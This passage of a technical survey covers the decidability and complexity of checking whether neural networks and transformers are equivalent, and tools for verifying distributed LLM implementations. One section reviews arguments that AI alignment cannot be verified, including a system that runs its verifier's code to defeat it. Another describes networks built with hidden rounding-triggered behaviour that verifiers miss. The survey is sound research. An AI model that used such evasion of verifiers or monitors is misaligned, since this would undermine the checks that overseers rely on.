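Reading the formula also helps with 3-SAT, the problem behind many of the hardness proofs. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle, 2026) reports new algorithms that run in 2^O(n/√(log n)) time for n variables and a number of clauses proportional to n. Without reading the formula, we would need about 2ⁿ queries in the worst case. This speedup doesn't disprove the scaled-down theorem, which is about polynomial time.

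In 2017, Impagliazzo and colleagues described the scaled-down theorem as open and argued that it would be hard to disprove. They showed that certain strong counterexamples would give unexpectedly small circuits for deciding whether a given circuit ever outputs 1, which would contradict a version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. That version has since been refuted, so the contradiction is no longer a reason to doubt that such counterexamples exist.

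### A model in a loop with external memory

Trying every input determines how a model responds to a single call. But an agent calls its model repeatedly and can store text between calls, so its overall computation may have no limit on time or memory.

A deterministic language model with a bounded context window is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, showed that adding an external memory that can grow without limit fundamentally changes what such a model can compute. Schuurmans connected Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B to this kind of memory. In each cycle, a simple program takes the next prompt from memory, inserts any stored values the prompt refers to, and calls the model. It then stores the values that the model's answer assigns, including which prompt comes next.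 The loop stops when the next prompt is the word "halt".

With suitable prompts and no change to its weights, the model simulated a universal Turing machine, which can run any program. This machine has 15 states and two symbols, so verifying the simulation only required checking the model's answers to at most 30 different prompts. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, a follow-up from 2024, showed that the external memory and the program that manages it are unnecessary if the model's output becomes part of its later input and the text can grow without limit.

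Rice's theorem does apply to such a system. No algorithm can decide, for every initial content of the memory, whether two such systems will behave alike. Recurrent networks have a built-in loop that carries values from one step of the input to the next. Bollig similarly proves that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary recurrent network accepts at least one input.

But Rice's theorem doesn't prevent us from proving that two agents are equivalent by comparing their models. If two models return the same text for every prompt that fits into the window, replacing one with the other leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged, whatever is in its memory and however long it runs. Epsilon-equivalence doesn't guarantee this, because a small difference in scores can change a token and therefore every later prompt.

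Two agents may behave alike even if their models are not equivalent, because the models may differ only on prompts that never come up. In general, no algorithm can decide whether a given prompt will ever come up.

Real computers have finite memory. A deterministic system with M bits of memory has at most 2ᴹ states, so if it runs for more than 2ᴹ steps without new input, it must repeat a state and will never halt. Whether it halts is therefore decidable in principle, but usually not in practice. Melo and colleagues suggest 2⁸⁰ steps as an example of a tractable limit, but one megabit of memory allows about 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ states.

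### Arguments against verifying AI systems

Melo and colleagues apply Rice's theorem to alignment, the question of whether an AI system does what its designers intend. They assume a computable test can judge each output, and ask whether an arbitrary system always passes. To show that no verifier can decide this, they imagine a system that contains the verifier's code and uses it to check itself. If the verdict is "aligned", the system produces an output that fails the test.

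This construction doesn't work against a verifier that tries every input to a bounded network. Such a verifier has to run the network at least once, so it takes longer than the network does. The network therefore can't fit the verifier's whole run inside its own computation.

Melo and colleagues anticipate the objection that real computers are finite. They reply that verifying any computer takes a much bigger one, which would itself need verifying, and so on. This is a reasonable concern about computing resources and trust in the verifier, but it doesn't make the original question undecidable.

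They propose designing AI systems to always halt, which they say would also make other non-trivial properties decidable. The step-counting program above shows that this is true only if the inputs are bounded too. A fixed limit on the total number of steps would be enough, because the system could then read only a limited amount of input.

Their other proposal is to check each output as the system runs and replace any that fails with a safe default. For equivalence, this would mean running both networks on each input and returning the reference network's output whenever they differ. The returned output would always match the reference network's, but the reference network would have to keep running, which defeats the purpose of compressing it.

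Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that restricting systems to finite hardware doesn't solve the problem either. The argument uses Trakhtenbrot's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary logical statement holds in every finite structure. The theorem's proof represents a halting run of a Turing machine as a finite grid that can be as large as necessary, so the theorem is about all finite sizes at once.

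Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a property of a single given finite structure is decidable, though often intractable. The equivalence of two networks with fixed weights and a fixed context window is such a property. Gumbau Mezquita's broader argument is about systems that keep modifying themselves, where a proof about the current version may not hold for the next. Gumbau Mezquita also assumes that general intelligence requires the ability to run any program on unlimited memory, which is doubtful because no physical computer has unlimited memory.

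*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) makes the more defensible claim that computational limits probably rule out a general procedure for certifying alignment in open-ended use. It acknowledges that some restricted systems and properties may still be easy to verify.

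## Equivalence of transformers when input length has no limit

Unlike GPT-2, some transformers don't store separate numbers for each position, so they can process texts of any length. Trying every input would therefore never end. Whether an algorithm can still decide equivalence depends on how the transformers compute attention and round numbers.

Researchers study this with transformers that read a text and either accept or reject it. Two such transformers are equivalent if they accept exactly the same texts. This is top-label equivalence with two labels, except that the input region contains every finite text.

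### Soft and hard attention

A transformer turns each token into a vector. An attention layer computes a query, a key and a value from the vector at each position. Position n's score for position m is the dot product of n's query and m's key. Softmax turns n's scores into weights that add up to 1, and the layer averages the values using those weights. A small ReLU network then combines the average with the position's own vector. Many language models use future masking, which lets each position attend only to earlier positions and, usually, itself.

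A unique-hard-attention transformer (UHAT) copies the vector from one position instead of averaging vectors from several. In the version that Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) study in *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct*, each position copies from the highest-scoring position that its mask allows. Each layer breaks ties by always choosing the leftmost position or always choosing the rightmost. The UHAT gets information about word order only from the masks and the tie-breaking. It accepts a text if a weighted sum of the numbers at the last position is positive.

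UHATs model softmax transformers with fixed precision, where every number has a fixed number of bits and very small attention weights round to zero. Since the weights add up to about 1, only a limited number of positions can keep a nonzero weight, however long the text is. Earlier researchers proved that UHATs can recognise everything that such softmax transformers can, so anything UHATs cannot recognise is also beyond fixed-precision softmax transformers. However, a proof that UHATs are hard to verify does not automatically apply to these transformers, because the hard cases may be UHATs that no softmax transformer of similar size can imitate.

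With exact arithmetic, the two kinds of attention differ more. *Counting Like Transformers* (2024) points out that softmax weights are never zero, so softmax can only approximate copying from one position. The approximation gets worse as the text gets longer. If one score is 10 higher than all the others, its position gets 96 percent of the weight among 1,000 positions but only 2 percent among a million.

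On the other hand, averaging lets a transformer count. If each *a* contributes 1 and each *b* contributes −1, the sign of the average shows which is more common. According to the survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023), transformers that use hard attention with leftmost tie-breaking cannot solve this majority problem. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) warns that theories based on hard attention may underestimate transformers for this reason.

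### A counter made from attention

Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that deciding whether two UHATs are equivalent is EXPSPACE-complete. EXPSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve using memory exponential in the length of the problem statement. As with the ReLU networks, they compare a UHAT with one that rejects everything, so the question becomes whether the first accepts any text.

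The hardness proof starts with a UHAT that accepts only long texts. In the four-bit version, these have the form

0000 a₁ # 0001 a₂ # 0010 a₃ # … # 1111 a₁₆ #

where each aᵢ is a letter. The UHAT has to check that each number is one higher than the number before it. Its first layers collect the four preceding bits at each # sign. In the next attention step, only earlier positions are visible, # signs score higher than other tokens, and ties go to the rightmost position. Each # therefore copies from the # just before it, and now holds both numbers.

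Adding 1 to a binary number changes its rightmost 0 to 1 and every 1 after it to 0. The remaining bits, written x, y and z here, stay the same. There are four cases to check:

| Position of the rightmost 0 | Previous number | Next number |
|---|---|---|
| Last bit | xyz0 | xyz1 |
| Third bit | xy01 | xy10 |
| Second bit | x011 | x100 |
| First bit | 0111 | 1000 |

ReLU layers can carry out this check because it uses only "and", "or" and "not". A later attention step detects any # where the check failed. Similar steps check that the count starts at 0000 and ends at 1111, and that each letter is allowed to follow the one before it.

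The shortest text this UHAT can accept has 16 blocks of six tokens, or 96 tokens. Each additional bit doubles the number of blocks but adds little to the UHAT's size. With 20 bits, the shortest accepted text has about 23 million tokens.

### From the counter to a tiling problem

The proof of EXPSPACE-hardness uses a tiling problem. Each tile is a square with a number on each edge, and the problem is to decide whether tiles of given types can fill a grid with 2ᴺ columns and any number of rows. Touching edges must have the same number, edges on the border must have 0, and the last tile must be of a given type.

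A text describes a tiling row by row. Each tile comes after its column number, and the count returns to zero at the start of each row. To compare a tile with its neighbour in the same row, the UHAT looks at the previous block, as before. The neighbour in the previous row is 2ᴺ blocks back, but attention can find it in one step. The score is the number of bits on which two column numbers agree:

Σₖ [bₖcₖ + (1 − bₖ)(1 − cₖ)],

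where b and c are the two numbers. Only blocks in the same column reach the maximum score of N, and rightmost tie-breaking selects the latest of them. In the first row, no earlier block is in the same column, so the UHAT checks whether the match is perfect and skips the comparison if it isn't.

This UHAT's size is polynomial in N and the number of tile types, and it accepts exactly the texts that describe correct tilings. The tiling problem is EXPSPACE-complete because one row can represent all 2ᴺ memory cells of a computer, and the next row can represent the same cells one step later. The numbers on the edges ensure that each step follows the computer's program, so a correct tiling records a complete run.

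### Counterexamples too long to write down

Suppose the program counts from zero to the largest number that fits in 2ⁿ bits. This takes at least 2^(2ⁿ) steps, and the tiling needs at least as many rows. The size of the resulting UHAT is polynomial in n, but the shortest text it accepts has at least 2^(2ⁿ) tokens. For n = 9, that is more than 10¹⁵⁴ tokens.

On every shorter text, this UHAT gives the same answer as one that rejects everything. The two are not equivalent, but no test that anyone could run would find a difference. A counterexample would be too long to write down, unlike a counterexample for ReLU networks.

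Converting both UHATs into finite automata doesn't avoid the problem, although an algorithm can compare two deterministic automata in polynomial time. If an automaton accepts any text at all, it accepts one no longer than its number of states, so the automaton for this UHAT would need at least 2^(2ⁿ) states.

### A formula for each transformer

To show that exponential memory is enough, Bergsträßer and colleagues translate each UHAT into linear temporal logic (LTL), a logic for statements about positions in a text. The basic statements identify the token at a position. We can combine them using "and", "or", "not", "since" and "until". The statement "p since q" is true at a position if q was true at some earlier position and p was true everywhere in between.

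The translation relies on the fact that a UHAT can produce at most exponentially many different vectors. Attention copies vectors instead of averaging them, so the numbers in them don't need more bits when the input gets longer. Each layer adds a limited number of bits, so every number in a vector has polynomially many. Attention scores can have more bits, but the UHAT uses them only to rank positions.

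For each layer and each vector v, the proof constructs a formula that is true exactly where the layer outputs v. Before the first layer, the formula lists the tokens that the UHAT turns into v. For an attention layer with future masking and rightmost tie-breaking, it considers every pair of vectors u and w that the layer would combine into v. The formula requires that

- the current position has the vector u,
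- some earlier position has the vector w,
- every position in between has a lower score than w, and
- no position before w has a higher score.

"Since" expresses the middle two conditions together. The formula for the whole UHAT lists the final vectors that lead to acceptance, and its length is exponential in the UHAT's size.

Sistla and Clarke showed in 1985 that an algorithm can compare two LTL formulas using memory polynomial in their length. For these formulas, that is exponential in the size of the UHATs. If any text satisfies an LTL formula, then some text of length at most exponential in the formula's length does. Two UHATs that are not equivalent therefore differ on some text of length at most doubly exponential in their size, so the example above is close to the worst case.

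Unlike the results for ReLU networks, this one rules out a polynomial-time algorithm without assuming that P and NP differ. According to the space hierarchy theorem, some problems in EXPSPACE need more than polynomial memory. A polynomial-time algorithm can use only polynomial memory, so it cannot solve an EXPSPACE-complete problem.

### Changing the rule for ties and the arithmetic

The hardness proof still works if every layer uses future masking and rightmost tie-breaking. With leftmost tie-breaking, attention from a tile can pick out the first tile in its column but not the most recent one, so this way of comparing neighbouring rows fails. The LTL formula for such a UHAT uses only "at some earlier position", not "since". Deciding whether any text satisfies a formula of this kind is NP-complete. Because the formula is exponentially long, deciding whether the UHAT accepts any text is in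 NEXPTIME. Deciding whether two of these UHATs are equivalent is in coNEXPTIME, because "exactly one of the two accepts" can be written as a formula of the same kind.

Equivalence is also easier to check for fixed-precision softmax transformers than the UHAT theorem suggests. In *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) find that a text of singly exponential length is enough to distinguish two different transformers if they round every number to a fixed number of bits, including inside attention. Their model has future masking but no positional encodings, which are numbers that represent each token's position. Softmax gives equal weight to equal scores, so this model has no tie-breaking rule that selects the latest match.

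Telling two transformers apart sometimes requires an exponentially long text. With p bits of precision, a one-layer transformer can check whether a text contains at least 2ᵖ copies of *a*. At 16 bits, this transformer differs from one that rejects everything only on texts with at least 65,536 tokens. Such texts can still have short descriptions. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) shows that the bound on length becomes polynomial if we write repeated parts as powers.

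Sälzer and colleagues studied encoders with positional encodings and no length limit. With fixed-width arithmetic and encodings that repeat periodically, deciding whether an encoder accepts at least one text is in NEXPTIME. With arbitrary encodings, the problem is still decidable, and it is NEXPTIME-hard. As with circuits, we can reduce equivalence to this problem by building an encoder that accepts a text when the two encoders being compared give different answers on it.

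### Exact averages make equivalence undecidable

If precision can grow with the length of the text, attention can count without limit. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) proves that no algorithm can then decide whether any given softmax transformer accepts at least one text. This holds even for transformers with only two attention layers and no masking or positional encodings.

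The proof uses attention layers in which all scores are equal, so that softmax computes a plain average. Suppose a text of n tokens has x copies of *a*, y copies of *b* and one end marker. One layer can compute the proportions x/n, y/n and 1/n at every position. To multiply two of them, such as x/n and y/n, the transformer keeps y/n at each *a*, replaces it with 0 elsewhere, and averages again, which gives xy/n². A ReLU can do the replacing. If s is 1 at each *a* and 0 elsewhere, then for any q between 0 and 1, ReLU(q − (1 − s)) equals q at each *a* and 0 elsewhere.

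A transformer can use these products to check whether the numbers of tokens solve an equation. For example, the text *aaabb* represents x = 3 and y = 2 in the equation x² = 2y² + 1. With the end marker, there are six tokens, so the proportions of *a*, *b* and the end marker are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Their squares are 1/4, 1/9 and 1/36. Since 1/4 = 2/9 + 1/36, the equation holds and the transformer accepts.

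A transformer of this kind accepts some text exactly when its equation has a solution in non-negative whole numbers. Hilbert's tenth problem was to find an algorithm that decides whether polynomial equations have whole-number solutions, and in 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that none exists. So no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary transformer is equivalent to one that rejects everything. Two layers are enough because extra variables can turn any polynomial equation into a system of quadratic ones.

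Transformers can learn comparisons like these, at least approximately. The same researchers trained softmax transformers on 500,000 texts of up to 500 tokens to decide whether the number of *b*s was at most the k-th power of the number of *a*s. For every k from 1 to 5, the best network was right on at least 99 percent of new texts in the same length range and at least 94 percent of texts with 501 to 1,000 tokens. But the undecidability proof requires a transformer that is right at every length.

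Undecidability doesn't require the precision to grow quickly. Sälzer and colleagues had already proved undecidability for a more complex kind of encoder, with hardmax attention and positional encodings, when the number of bits grows only logarithmically with the text's length. Yang and colleagues prove it for two-layer softmax transformers that use future masking and round to a fixed number of bits everywhere except inside attention.

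The transformers in that proof only add and compare counts, so the text has to contain the steps of the multiplication. To represent 2 × 3 = 6, for example, the text contains *xx* followed by three copies of *zzywwv*. At each *y*, the transformer checks that the number of *z*s so far minus the number of *w*s so far equals the number of *x*s. At each *v*, it checks that there are as many *z*s as *w*s so far. Together with checks on the order of the letters, these ensure that the number of *z*s equals the number of *x*s times the number of *y*s.

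For such transformers, the length of the shortest counterexample has no computable upper bound in terms of their size. If it did, we could decide whether any two transformers are equivalent by calculating the bound and trying every text up to that length.

### Softmax transformers that write intermediate steps

The transformers discussed so far answer after reading the text once. A transformer with chain of thought writes tokens and reads them back before it answers. Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025) prove in *Softmax Transformers Are Turing-Complete* that softmax transformers with chain of thought can carry out any computation. Earlier proofs for chain of thought used hard attention.

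The transformer simulates a counter machine, which has several counters that it can change and compare with zero. Each new token records one step. A counter's current value is the sum of its changes over all the steps so far, and attention can compare this sum with zero.

The theorem has several conditions:

- The transformer can write any number of tokens.
- It multiplies attention scores by the logarithm of the text's length, so that one position can keep most of the weight in a long text.
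- Some neurons jump from 0 to 1 at a threshold. ReLU neurons can approximate this as closely as necessary for any fixed length.
- To handle arbitrary inputs, it needs relative positional encodings, which change a score depending on where the two tokens are. Without them, the construction still works for inputs that repeat a single token, but the counting language behind it cannot recognise palindromes.

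As with agents that have unlimited external memory, Rice's theorem makes the equivalence of such transformers undecidable. Real systems don't meet the first condition.

### Exact softmax and real-valued inputs

Exponentials cause a different difficulty, even for inputs of fixed length. Solving a linear program for each phase combination doesn't work for smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, eˣ/(eˣ + 1). Softmax computes this same function from the two scores x and 0.

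*DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) proves that verification of feed-forward networks that use ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and ln(ReLU(x) + 1) is decidable if and only if a question by Alfred Tarski has a positive answer. Tarski had found an algorithm that decides every statement about real numbers built from addition, multiplication, comparisons, "for all" and "there is". The question, open since the 1950s, is whether such an algorithm exists if the statements may also contain the exponential function.

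The answer is yes if Schanuel's conjecture is true. The conjecture states that if n complex numbers are linearly independent over the rationals, then at least n of these numbers and their exponentials are algebraically independent, meaning they satisfy no nontrivial polynomial equation with rational coefficients. Macintyre and Wilkie first derived decidability from the conjecture, and Berarducci and Gallinaro (2026) give another proof in *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field*. The conjecture is still open, and D'Aquino and Eterović (2026) also have to assume it in *Revisiting the conjectures of Shapiro and Schanuel*.

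We can write the equivalence of two softmax transformers on real-valued inputs of fixed length as a statement about real numbers that uses exponentials. If Schanuel's conjecture is true, this equivalence is therefore also decidable, though the algorithm may not be fast.

The open question matters only in borderline cases, such as when the largest difference between two networks is exactly ε. Isac and colleagues note that deciding whether a network's output can reach a given value is NP-complete if the answer may be off by a small tolerance. For language models, whose inputs are tokens, the borderline cases are ties between scores, because calculating two scores to more and more digits eventually shows which is larger unless they are equal. This difficulty doesn't arise on real hardware, which rounds every number.

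The table summarises how the assumptions affect the problem. Except in the first and last two rows, texts can have any length.

| Assumptions | Deciding equivalence |
|---|---|
| At most n tokens, with n in unary; sufficiently expressive encoders | coNP-complete |
| UHATs with any masking and tie-breaking | EXPSPACE-complete |
| UHATs with future masking and leftmost tie-breaking only | in coNEXPTIME |
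| Softmax with future masking, no positional encodings and fixed precision throughout | in coNEXPTIME |
| Softmax or hardmax with fixed-width arithmetic and periodic positional encodings | in coNEXPTIME |
| The same with arbitrary positional encodings | decidable, coNEXPTIME-hard |
| Two layers of softmax attention with precision that grows with the text | undecidable |
| Softmax with unlimited chain of thought, under the conditions above | undecidable |
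| Fixed length, real-valued inputs and exact exponentials | decidable if Schanuel's conjecture is true |
| The same, but allowing a small error in borderline cases | in coNP |

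## Large models with the same weights in different implementations

Despite the hardness results, researchers have proved equivalence for language models with hundreds of billions of parameters, in the special case where both versions have the same weights and differ only in how they organise the calculation.

Engineers need such proofs because the largest models don't fit on one graphics processor (GPU). They describe the calculation as if a single device performed it, then divide it among thousands by cutting up arrays of numbers, sending the pieces to different devices and combining the partial results. A mistake often produces wrong numbers without causing a crash. *TrainVerify* (Lu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) reports between 25 and 28 such bugs in each of three systems for distributed training. Developers and users of one system took months to locate a single scaling error. Testing is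 difficult because nobody can run the full-size model on one device for comparison. Small numerical differences between versions are also normal and can hide a real mistake.

### A matrix product on two devices

We can write each implementation as a computation graph, in which every node is an operation, such as a matrix product, and every edge carries a tensor (an array of numbers) from one operation to the next. We then have to prove that the two graphs give the same outputs for the same inputs.

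Suppose the single-device version computes C = AB, where A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Then C has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). To divide the work between two devices, we give the first device the first column of A and the first row of B. Their product C₁ has rows (5, 6) and (15, 18). The second device gets the second column of A and the second row of B, and computes C₂, with rows (14, 16) and (28, 32). Adding C₁ and C₂ gives C.

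This works for any numbers. The entry of C in row i and column j is

aᵢ₁b₁ⱼ + aᵢ₂b₂ⱼ,

where the first device computes the first term and the second device computes the second.

*It Takes Two to Entangle* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug at ByteDance in which the two matrices were divided in incompatible ways. In our example, the first device would get the first row of A and the first column of B, and the second device would get the second row and the second column. They would compute 19 and 50, but not 22 or 43. The intermediate tensors at ByteDance still had the expected sizes, so checking sizes could not reveal the bug.

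### Symbolic tensors and matching stages

TrainVerify, a tool by Lu and colleagues, compares two graphs of a full training step, including the gradient calculation. It replaces the numbers in the tensors, including the weights, with real-valued variables, so each output becomes a formula. The SMT solver Z3 then checks whether the two graphs' formulas are equal for all values of the variables.

The formulas for a whole model would be far too long, so TrainVerify cuts both graphs into matching stages. It finds the cuts from a record of how to rebuild each original tensor from its pieces, either by joining them or by adding them up. In the example, the record would include C = C₁ + C₂. For each stage, the tool assumes that the inputs correspond as recorded and proves that the outputs do too. If every stage passes, the outputs of the whole model correspond, because each stage assumes only what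 earlier stages prove. The tool can check many stages at once.

A single stage may still have millions of variables, so TrainVerify also shrinks the tensors. Every entry of a matrix product comes from the same formula, applied to a different row and column, so checking a few entries is enough. The shrunken matrices must leave at least two terms in each sum so that there is an addition to check. Lu and colleagues prove that equivalence at the small size implies equivalence at full size if the positions of the inputs to each formula change linearly with the position of the output. This is because two linear patterns that agree at the first position and one step along each axis agree everywhere. Operations that don't fit this pattern, such as looking up a token's vector in a table, need separate treatment.

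TrainVerify proved equivalence for these training plans on one 32-core server:

| Model | Parameters | GPUs in the plan | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 512 | 0.2 hours |
| Llama 3 | 70 billion | 512 | 2.4 hours |
| Llama 3 | 405 billion | 8,192 | 8.0 hours |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16 billion | 128 | 0.4 hours |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 236 billion | 512 | 2.4 hours |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 2,048 | 9.0 hours |

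Verification time hardly depends on the size of the original tensors. It grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers, and faster when many devices share each operation.

To test whether TrainVerify finds bugs, Lu and colleagues reproduced 14 known bugs in plans for the smallest Llama 3 model. TrainVerify caught all 14, each within a minute. It also found new problems in nnScaler, the framework that produced the plans. In some of nnScaler's example plans, several devices each processed part of a text, but each treated its own part as the beginning of the text.

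The proof assumes that the single-device graph is correct, so any mistake there carries over. It also assumes that the libraries that perform the operations and send data between devices work properly. Lu and colleagues defined about 40 operations by hand for Z3, and the proof covers only those definitions. Engineers sometimes use deliberate approximations, such as limiting which machines can process a token in DeepSeek-V3. TrainVerify can replace these with the exact calculation before comparing the graphs, but then the proof doesn't cover them.

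### Rewrite rules and equality saturation

Wang and colleagues' tool, Entangle, reasons about whole tensors instead of individual numbers. It uses rewrite rules, each of which states that two expressions are equal. For the matrix product, it proceeds as follows:

1. Start with C = AB.
2. Replace A with A₁ and A₂ side by side, and B with B₁ on top of B₂. The user provides this information about the inputs.
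3. Apply the rule for multiplying matrices in blocks, which gives A₁B₁ + A₂B₂.
4. Look up these products in the distributed graph, where C₁ = A₁B₁ and C₂ = A₂B₂. The result is C = C₁ + C₂.

In a larger graph, many rules may apply at each step, and replacing an expression too early can remove the form that a later rule needs. Equality saturation avoids this by keeping every form. It stores expressions in an e-graph, a data structure that groups equal expressions into classes, and applies rules until they produce nothing new. If two expressions share a class, applying the same operation to both produces expressions that also share a class. For example, if A₁B₁ and C₁ are equal, so are ReLU(A₁B₁) and ReLU(C₁).

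Some rules, such as one that cuts a tensor in two at any row, could produce endless or useless variants. Entangle applies these rules only if some of the resulting expressions already appear in the e-graph.

Entangle goes through the single-device graph one operation at a time and tries to rebuild each result from the distributed tensors by only rearranging, joining or adding them. Suppose each device in the example applied a ReLU to its partial result before the sum. With partial results of 5 and −3, the correct output is ReLU(5 − 3) = 2, but the devices would output 5 and 0, which add up to 5. Entangle would find no valid way to rebuild the correct output and would report that its search failed at the ReLU.

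Wang and colleagues checked one layer each of GPT, Llama 3, Qwen2 and a ByteDance model, with each form of division splitting the work in two. Each check took less than two minutes. They also checked up to eight layers of GPT and Llama 3, with the work divided up to eight ways, and no check took longer than 245 seconds. Except for the ByteDance model, the checks covered only the forward pass, which computes outputs but not gradients. They argue that one layer is enough because all the layers use the same operations. This is reasonable if every layer receives its input divided in the same way.

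Entangle detected nine real bugs, including a previously unknown one in the ByteDance model. For three of the nine, the user had to specify how the outputs should be combined. For example, if a program fails to add two partial gradients, Entangle can still find that their sum equals the correct gradient, so the user has to state that each device should already hold the sum.

Entangle can raise false alarms, because it assumes that both graphs perform operations in the same order and use the same optimisations. If it finds a way to rebuild the outputs, that relation is the proof, provided the rewrite rules are correct. Wang and colleagues wrote many of these rules themselves, based on mathematical definitions and the documentation for PyTorch, a machine-learning framework.

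### Implementations from different frameworks

Two programs for the same model may also differ because separate teams wrote them. Hugging Face's Transformers library contains reference versions of many language models, while vLLM has versions optimised for speed. The two versions of a model may use different operations or matrix layouts, and one may combine steps that the other runs separately. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (Zhan, Xia and Hu, 2026) uses a tool called Emerge to compare such programs. Emerge proposes its own rules, while earlier e-graph tools such as Entangle, Aerify and Scalify depend on hand-written ones.

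Emerge runs both programs on sample inputs and looks for tensors with matching values, rearranging one of them if necessary. It then proposes a rule that would explain the match. In GPT-2, for instance, the two programs compute the same weighted sum with different operations, and one stores the weight matrix with its rows and columns swapped. Emerge proposes a rule that relates the two operations. It tries to prove simple rules with Z3 and tests the others on random inputs.

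For five models, Emerge concluded that the two programs were equivalent. The checks took from 11 seconds for a 70-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to 350 seconds for a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model. Of the 86 rules it used, it proved 64 and only tested the other 22. Many of the tested rules involve attention, so the results for whole models are not complete proofs.

Emerge detected 10 of 13 known bugs and found eight new problems, which the developers confirmed. One of the new problems was that vLLM left out a scaling step that the first Qwen model needs for long texts. Two of the three bugs Emerge missed were in code that the sample inputs never reached. By default, Emerge also treats weights as matching if they agree within a tolerance of about 0.01, so it could accept a slightly rounded copy of the weights as the original.

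### Why size matters less here

These tools don't need to analyze what the weights make the model do. Even if the weights encode a logical formula, as in the hardness proofs, both implementations contain the same formula, so the tools don't have to solve it.

Phase combinations cause no difficulty either, because two ReLUs with equal inputs have equal outputs, whether the neurons are on or off. The same is true of softmax, so the tools can compare two copies of it without an answer to Tarski's question about the exponential function.

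A proof with symbolic weights holds for every choice of weights, so it remains valid when training changes them. It also holds for all real inputs of the right shape, not only those in a bounded region. But symbolic equivalence is a stricter requirement than equivalence for one particular set of weights. For example, if one program leaves out a bias that is zero in the other, the symbolic proof fails even though the two programs always give the same outputs.

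The method depends on matching each operation with its counterpart. If the weights differ, matching operations usually produce different outputs, so comparing the models requires other methods.

### Rounding depends on the order of addition

TrainVerify's variables stand for real numbers, and the rule for multiplying matrices in blocks is exact only for real numbers. Computers round after every operation, and the standard 32-bit floating-point format keeps only 24 significant binary digits. Above 2²⁴ = 16,777,216, the format can't represent odd numbers, so 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216.

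Suppose an entry of a matrix product is the sum of four terms:

2²⁴ + 1 + 1 − 2²⁴.

The exact value of 2²⁴ + 1 + 1 − 2²⁴ is 2. In 32-bit floating point, a single device that adds from left to right rounds away both ones and gets 0. If two devices split the work, the first adds 2²⁴ + 1 and gets 2²⁴, and the second adds 1 − 2²⁴ and gets −16,777,215, which is exact. Their results sum to 1. If this sum is the score for one label and another label has a score of 0.5, the two versions choose different labels, although they are equivalent over the real numbers.

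The differences are usually much smaller. In 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. But even a difference this small can change the text a language model generates if two tokens have nearly equal scores.

The order of addition can depend on the hardware, the software library and the batch size, which is the number of inputs processed at once. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks to exploit this. They added a neuron to a digit classifier. The neuron computed a sum whose result depended on the order of addition, and it changed the network's answers if the result differed from the expected value. On the same GPU and software, one of these networks classified 0.11 percent of test images correctly when it received one image at a time, and 98.11 percent when it received ten at a time.

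Two copies of this network give different answers to almost every test image if one runs with a batch size of one and the other with a batch size of ten. A file comparison would still show that the copies are identical, and a proof over the real numbers would still show that they are equivalent.

### Verified networks that fail when they run

Szász and colleagues also tested eight verifiers for single networks, including β-CROWN, on which α,β-CROWN builds. None reliably detected the planted behaviour when it depended on whether the network ran with 32-bit or 64-bit numbers. The verifiers also failed on the hardest of three networks whose planted behaviour depends on the order of addition, although none of the eight hardware and software set-ups tested triggered that network's behaviour. Many verifiers account for rounding in their own calculations, but they do so to bound the network's exact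 output, so the output a device computes may lie outside those bounds.

Proofs about ordinary trained networks can also fail when the networks run. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, trained two image classifiers and used the verifier MIPVerify to prove that small changes to certain images could not change the label. They dimmed each image until the verifier could only just prove this, then searched for a small change that altered the label when the network actually ran. They tried 32 images from each of two datasets on five implementations of the same network, and in 82 of the 320 cases they found a change that the verifier had ruled out.

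One implementation, which uses a faster but less accurate method for convolutions, failed in 32 of its 64 cases, while the most reliable one failed in 8. Jia and Rinard chose images close to the point where the proof fails, so these numbers don't measure how often such failures happen in normal use. But *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports similar failures for unaltered test images.

### Proofs that include rounding

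One way to close the gap is to bound the rounding error separately. If two implementations each produce scores within r of the exact ones, their scores differ by at most 2r. As with epsilon-equivalence, they choose the same label wherever the lead is large enough, which here means more than 2r in the exact scores. A standard bound on the error from adding n numbers in any order, in 32-bit arithmetic without overflow, is (n − 1) × 2⁻²⁴ times the sum of their absolute values. For the four terms above, the bound is about 6, and the actual errors were 2 and 1. For 16,384 terms, it is about 0.1 percent of the sum of the absolute values. Since each layer can magnify earlier errors, the bound for a whole language model would probably be too loose to be useful.

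Another option is to fix the order of addition and have the verifier follow it. Szász and colleagues show that simple interval bounds are then valid for the network as it runs, if the verifier also uses the same precision and rounding rules. But such a proof applies only to one set-up, and forcing a GPU to add in a fixed order may make it slower.

Integer arithmetic avoids the problem, because the order of addition doesn't matter as long as no sum overflows. The proof for the divided matrix product then holds exactly, although comparing low-bit networks with different weights is still coNP-complete. Jia and Rinard suggest a related method for floating-point hardware. If all activations are multiples of one number and all weights are multiples of another, every exact sum is a multiple of the product of those two numbers. As long as the sum's rounding error is less than half that product, rounding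 to the nearest multiple recovers the exact sum.

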